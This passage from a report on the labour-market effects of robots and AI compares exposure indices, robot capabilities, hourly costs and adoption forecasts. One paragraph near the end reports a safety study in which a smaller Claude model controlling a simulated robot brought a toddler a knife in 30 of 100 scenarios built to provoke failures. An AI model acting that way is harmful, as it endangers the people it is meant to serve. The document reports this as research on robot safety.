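The result for women seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that technology favoured occupations with many women. Both results can be true if women lost routine factory work and moved into growing service jobs. Blanas and colleagues did find signs that women had moved away from routine tasks.

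### Robots and AI exposure in Europe

Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, combined data on robots and AI in a panel of 18 industries in 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019. He measured robots per 1,000 workers and gave each industry an AI score based on how closely its occupations matched areas where AI had made progress. Communication, professional services and education scored highest on AI, and agriculture and construction scored lowest.

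An industry with an average AI score had about 0.2% less employment for each 1% increase in robots per worker. The link was weaker where the AI score was higher:

% change in employment = (−0.208 + 0.263 × AI score) × % change in robots per worker

The formula gives these results for a 10% increase in robots per worker:

| Industry | AI score | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | −0.869 | −4.4% |
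| Construction | −0.496 | −3.4% |
| Manufacturing | −0.312 | −2.9% |
| Health and social work | 0.240 | −1.4% |
| Finance | 0.583 | −0.5% |

The data are not strong enough to support Mammadov's suggestion that AI may soften the losses from robots by moving workers into tasks that machines complement. Each industry's AI score is the same in every year and country, and it describes the kind of work people do there, not whether they use AI. The table may therefore show only that robots affect employment less in industries with a lot of office work. After adjusting for fixed differences between industries, Mammadov found no clear link between the AI score itself and employment.

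The link between robots and job losses also arises partly because robot use is measured as robots per 1,000 workers. If a factory has 10 robots and 1,000 workers, and a recession costs 100 of the workers their jobs, the measure rises from 10 to 11.1 although the factory has bought no robots. The job losses then appear to be linked to an increase in robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduced this problem by fixing the number of workers at an earlier date and using an instrumental variable, so their estimates are better evidence of the effects of robots.

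In European industries with higher AI scores, more robots were associated with smaller job losses but weaker growth in wages and output, so the pay results also do not fit the idea that AI protects workers. Mammadov also found smaller job losses in Central and Eastern Europe than in Western Europe, and Madoń similarly found larger pay gains for some manual workers in the eastern countries.

### Japan and the problem of a single score

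*Automation Risk, Innovative Capital, and Labour Market Outcomes* (Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2026) puts AI and robots on one scale by using experts' ratings of what machines can do. A Japanese government database rates the level a job requires in each of 53 skills and abilities. Thirteen specialists in AI and robotics rated the level machines could reach in each skill or ability in 2024, 2030 and 2040.

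The index is roughly the share of a job's requirements that machines can meet. Suppose a job requires a level of 4 in dexterity and 1 in arithmetic, and machines reach 3 in dexterity and 5 in arithmetic. Machines can meet only the arithmetic requirement, so the job scores about 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. Data entry and jobs in packaging, logistics and sales were among the highest-scoring of 487 occupations.

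Industries that invested more in software, computers, communications equipment and robots had shorter working hours and lower wages. The losses were considerably smaller in jobs with low automation scores. Highly educated, young and male workers were less vulnerable to these technologies in the first place, and a low score also protected them more than it protected others.

These results suggest that technology can hold down pay as well as employment, but they cannot show whether robots or software were responsible, because the investment measure and the automation score each combine the two. A data entry keyer, who competes with software, and a packer, who competes with a robotic arm, can both score highly. With only 13 experts, a few unusual opinions could also change the ranking. Fukao and colleagues accept that such judgements may be hard to replicate.

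Measures of AI alone also have problems. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, co-written by David Autor, studied American job vacancies using three AI scores, including Webb's, because each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do. Workplaces with many AI-exposed tasks hired fewer people for jobs that did not involve AI. The effect was too small to detect in the employment or wages of whole occupations and industries. The study describes AI as it was before chatbots. To compare generative AI with robots properly, researchers would need records of how much each firm uses both, over enough years for slow changes in hiring and pay to appear.

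## What robots can do now, and at what cost

Records of past automation are a poor guide to new machines, so researchers rate what the technology can do and match the ratings to the work people do. Two groups did this for robots in autumn 2026. Robots score highly on the work of drivers and warehouse staff and much lower on nursing, but people are still cheaper for nearly all tasks.

### How researchers score exposure to AI

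Many studies of generative AI, including Massenkoff and McCrory's work on unemployment, use task ratings that Tyna Eloundou and others published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a worker do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A job with four equally important tasks that score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 has an average exposure of 0.375.

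Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* points out that the ratings describe a model from early 2023 and a list of separate tasks for American jobs. The ratings are also a poor measure of how much people use language models. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that language models could in theory handle 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but that people were using Claude for only 33%.

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities instead of tasks. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, records how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, such as written comprehension, finger dexterity and stamina. Felten and his co-authors asked people how closely various uses of AI related to each ability. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities that are closely related to AI.

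Low-paid, repetitive jobs scored high on older measures of exposure to computerisation, while analytical, administrative and managerial jobs score high on newer ones, according to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations labour agency.

### Matching robots to human abilities

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied the ability method to robots. They used a language model to condense 78 documents about robotics into 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over ground and sensing touch. They then used another model to rate, from 0 to 4, how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities. They averaged 20 ratings for each pair and divided by four to get a value between 0 and 1.

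An ability's relatedness to robots is the sum of its values for 16 capabilities, each worth up to 1 point. Manual dexterity scores 7.00 out of a possible 16. The four capabilities for handling objects contribute the full 4 points, physically helping people adds 0.97, and the other 11 capabilities add about 2 in total.

An occupation's score is a weighted average:

exposure = sum of (relatedness × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

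Importance is how much the ability matters in the job, and level is how much of it the job demands. The example below uses only three abilities. The relatedness figures come from Sartor and colleagues, but the weights (importance × level) are invented.

| Ability | Relatedness to robots | Weight for a packer | Weight for a telemarketer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
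| Static strength (lifting, pushing) | 3.51 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Oral expression | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The packer's score is (0.40 × 7.00 + 0.30 × 3.51 + 0.10 × 1.54) ÷ 0.80, or about 5.0. The same calculation gives the telemarketer about 2.1. The real index uses all 52 abilities and rescales the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Telemarketers rank 772nd out of 774 occupations, while lorry drivers, forklift operators and sewing machine operators are in the top ten.

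Sewing machine operators rank second, although de Vries and colleagues treated sewing clothes as work that robots can do little of. This shows a weakness of the method. Sartor and colleagues told the language model to ignore cost and whether today's robots can do the work, so they call their scores an upper bound on where robots could affect work.

The index also measures little more than how physical a job is. As a check, the researchers ignored the 16 capabilities and scored every physical or movement ability 1 and every other ability 0. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original.

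### Jobs that suit robots and jobs that suit AI

Higher-paid jobs tend to be less exposed to robots, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between pay and exposure (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings, and 0 no relationship). The correlation with required education is stronger, at −0.71. The link with pay is probably weaker because some manual trades pay well and some telephone and office jobs pay poorly.

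Sartor and colleagues could compare the two technologies directly because Felten and his co-authors had scored AI in the same way. The table shows scores for some of their 22 job families, where 0 is the score of the average occupation.

| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
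| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93 across the 22 families. Some of this comes from the formula. Each score is an average over the same 52 abilities, so when a job relies more on physical abilities, mental ones automatically get less weight.

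However, separate evidence supports the AI ranking. Mertens and others (2026) asked experienced workers whether they would accept language models' output on real tasks. The answers, combined with an estimate of how many tasks such models could speed up, imply that models could complete 12% of tasks in construction and 52% in computing. Those figures pool 41 models from 2023 to 2025, so they understate what current models can do.

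Low-paid care and personal service jobs score near the middle on robots and below average on AI. Care workers lift and wash people, which resembles what robots do, but they also talk to clients and watch over them. The comparison probably omits the largest care occupation. It excludes 92 occupations whose official codes have changed, and includes only 2.1 million healthcare support workers, although the United States has more than 4 million home health and personal care aides. It also includes only 0.2 million computer workers, so it must omit most software developers.

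Robot exposure is also less widespread than AI exposure. About 18% of American workers work in industries that Sartor and colleagues class as highly exposed to robots, compared with 43% for AI. The robot share is 24% in Kentucky and 12% in New York.

### What today's robots can do

*What work can robots do?* (2026), an Anthropic study by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, covers about 900 American occupations and 19,000 tasks. A language model judged whether robots that have already been demonstrated could do each physical task, and in what settings. A Korean news report describes these settings (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*).

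| Rating | Where a robot can do the task | Example of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere yet | – |
| 1 | Only in a place designed for robots | Assembly line |
| 2 | In a reasonably orderly workplace | Warehouse |
| 3 | In unpredictable surroundings | Public road |

Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time, and robots can do 74% of that work, or 34% of all working time, in at least one setting. Most of that 34% is feasible only in limited settings, so a robot could do much of it on an assembly line but not on a building site. Adding tasks that language models could do or speed up brings the total to about 80% of working time.

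The two robot indices mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but they differ on some skilled manual work. Installation and repair scores well above average in Sartor and colleagues' index because it relies on hands and movement, but Anthropic finds that robots can do little general repair work even in highly controlled surroundings. Dentists also score highly on Sartor and colleagues' index and near zero on Anthropic's. An electrician's work is therefore much more like what engineers want robots to do than what robots can do now.

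Anthropic tests its language models as robot controllers, so it has a commercial interest in this subject too. Its claim that robots can do three-quarters of physical work is weaker than it sounds, because a task can count as feasible after one demonstration in a favourable setting.

### Reliability, speed and unfamiliar objects

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, places each of 14 tasks in one of five stages, from early research to full commercial use. The table shows seven tasks that resemble low-paid work.

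| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Reliability and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, near human speed |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Reliable, but only in small zones |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About 95% reliable, four times slower than a person |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on jeans |
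| Taking out rubbish | Significant limits in the lab | About ten times slower, whole task not yet shown |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Whole task not yet shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | People still peel and chop the ingredients |

A robot's errors add up when a job has many steps. If it has a 95% chance of completing each of ten steps, it finishes all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time, and somebody has to deal with the other 40%.

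Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. A robot working those hours can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower than the person. One that is four times slower does five hours' worth of human work.

They consider the main obstacle to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Robots can fold towels in commercial laundries without it because towels are all much the same. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. A robot that cleaned hotel rooms would need transfer because guests leave different things in different places.

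Robots' difficulty in transferring skills to new settings also explains how Anthropic can rate most physical work as feasible for robots while Rivière and Denain find that robots can still do most handling tasks only in the lab. For now, this difficulty protects cleaners and carers in private homes much more than people who do similar work in a laundry.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Anthropic's researchers estimate that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Packing is one of the occupations where robots come closest to competing on cost. According to 최, robots can do 97% of the work, so an employer would need few extra machines or people for the rest.

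Welding is much more expensive to automate. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Machines that did all of this would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. An employer may still buy a robot for the welding itself and keep a person for everything else, which would reduce the number of welders without replacing the whole job.

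Digit, a two-legged robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, moves plastic boxes in warehouses and factories. Agility has published Digit's cost, and Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that a lease costs about $102,000 a year, including software and maintenance. Spreading the $25,000 set-up fee over five years adds $5,000 a year.

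cost per hour = $107,000 ÷ hours worked in a year

The last column shows the cost if it takes two robots to match one worker, as the bank JPMorgan estimates for today's humanoids.

| Hours worked per week | Cost per robot hour | Cost of matching one worker for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $103 |
| 68 | $30 | $61 |
| 120 | $17 | $34 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, so Digit starts to save money when it works about 68 hours a week. But this assumes Digit works as fast as a person, and Agility has not published how many boxes Digit moves in an hour. If JPMorgan is right, Digit would cost more than the worker even at 120 hours a week.

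The robot has to run even longer each week to match the cost of a hand packer earning the median wage of about $17 an hour. If benefits and taxes brought the employer's cost to $22 an hour, a robot as fast as the packer would break even at about 94 hours a week, more than a firm with a single shift could run it.

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35, mainly because they include different costs. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary written with an investor, Minevich (2026) explains that the $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, leaves out the cost of buying or leasing the robot. Minevich also reports Agility's estimate that its next robot will cost about $400,000 over five years. That comes to $40 an hour on one shift and about $20 on two.

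### Forty years to reach 10%

Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive in 10% of job tasks. Prices would fall by about 70% in that time. The machines that could replace the welder would then cost $59 an hour, still more than the welder earns today.

The forecast is very sensitive to the 3% rate. The table shows how long the same falls would take at other rates, if nothing else changed. The last row uses the 14% that Liu and colleagues assumed for AI, based on past computer prices.

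| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until 10% of tasks are cost-competitive | Years until machines match the welder's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 14% | 8 | 11 |

Robot prices are unlikely to fall as fast as computer prices did, because motors, gears and batteries do not shrink the way transistors do. But the cost of each task also depends on how fast the robot works. If better software doubled a robot's speed, the cost of moving each box would halve at once, while a price decline of 3% a year would take 23 years to halve it. A forecast based only on the price trend therefore leaves out faster work through better software, the improvement that robot companies are working hardest on.

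A modest price cut would change little in the near term. 최 reports that if robots became 20% cheaper, they would be competitive in work that takes up 0.8% of working hours. For most physical work, a 20% cut would not bring robots to the break-even point.

Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. By Anthropic's estimate, about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach each year. Robots still cannot do 26% of physical work, and at that pace the share would fall to about 21% in ten years.

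Anthropic's researchers found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in occupations that their index rates as more exposed to robots. This is weak evidence that robots caused the losses, because the same occupations also faced imports, weaker unions and simpler machines such as conveyors. And if robots are still too expensive for 99.7% of tasks, they can hardly have displaced people from most of the work they are able to do. That figure may be so high partly because the tasks robots took over cheaply have since disappeared from job descriptions and are no longer rated.

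### How many robots are at work

Humanoid robots attract the most attention because they could, in principle, use the same stairs, shelves and tools as people. Manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). About 70% of the 2026 shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, leaving about 7,500 robots for real work.

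These robots have done very little work so far. Agility's have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites in nearly three years, Minevich reports. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the robots' total roughly matches the hours of ten full-time employees over that period. Agility had $1.78 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million.

Trials at other companies have also been narrow. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months before Figure retired them. Employers pay about $500,000 to try Digit through Agility's trial programme. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

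Even a leading robot maker still relies on manual labour. The Chinese company Unitree made almost 32,000 robots of various kinds in 2025, but its prospectus describes assembly as "currently mainly manual" (Chen, 2026, *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*). All of its machinery was worth about $1.7 million, or about $50 for each robot it made that year.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. IDC expects yearly shipments of humanoid robots to pass 750,000 by 2030. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, which would be more than a million a year from one company. He expects Tesla to start selling its robots to other firms around the end of 2027.

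If IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoid robots a year is right, all of them are put to work, and it takes two to replace one person, they would replace 375,000 people a year worldwide. The United States alone has nearly 3 million hand labourers who move freight and stock. Wheeled robots and fixed arms would add to the total, and Gartner expects them to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

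Software can spread faster than robots because no factory has to build each copy, although firms are slow to reorganise around it too. A 2026 study by Yu and others, cited by Sartor and colleagues, found AI deeply integrated in only 11% of the large American companies in the S&P 500. But trying a chatbot can cost an employer a few dollars a month, compared with half a million dollars for a trial of Digit.

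### What could bring the date forward

Unitree's G1 humanoid costs $13,500 and Figure's latest about $130,000, according to Rivière and Denain. Spread over five years of single shifts, the G1's price comes to $1.35 an hour. But when a G1 watered plants in a demonstration, it poured some of the water on the leaves and the floor. A cheap robot saves an employer little if it cannot do the job, and Sartor and colleagues note that installation is also a major cost compared with the hardware.

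General robot models, which are AI systems that learn from many robots and tasks, could reduce several costs at once. Engineers do not have to program every movement, and if the models work well, one robot could move boxes at night and load machines by day, which would keep it busy enough to pay for itself. Installation may also get cheaper. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed a set of tasks with a four-legged robot about 20 times faster than the fastest team of people, none of whom were robotics experts.

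General language models are also learning to control robots, with mixed results. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for that robot. The models are improving quickly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a general model, Astra, handled objects better than the best models built for robots.

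Their experiments suggest that care work will take longer to automate. They put recent Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real robots would not fail this often. But a warehouse can tolerate a dropped parcel much more easily than a family or nursing home can tolerate a mistake like this, and regulators are likely to be stricter about care robots.

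Past forecasts are a reason to distrust any predicted date. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Both forecasts were too early, but general robot models did not exist then, so new forecasts will not necessarily be wrong in the same way.

Higher wages would also bring the date forward. If the worker in Agility's comparison cost 20% more, or $36.60 an hour, Digit would break even at 56 hours a week instead of 68. Among low-paid workers, this matters most to packers and people who move boxes, because robots can already do much of their work.
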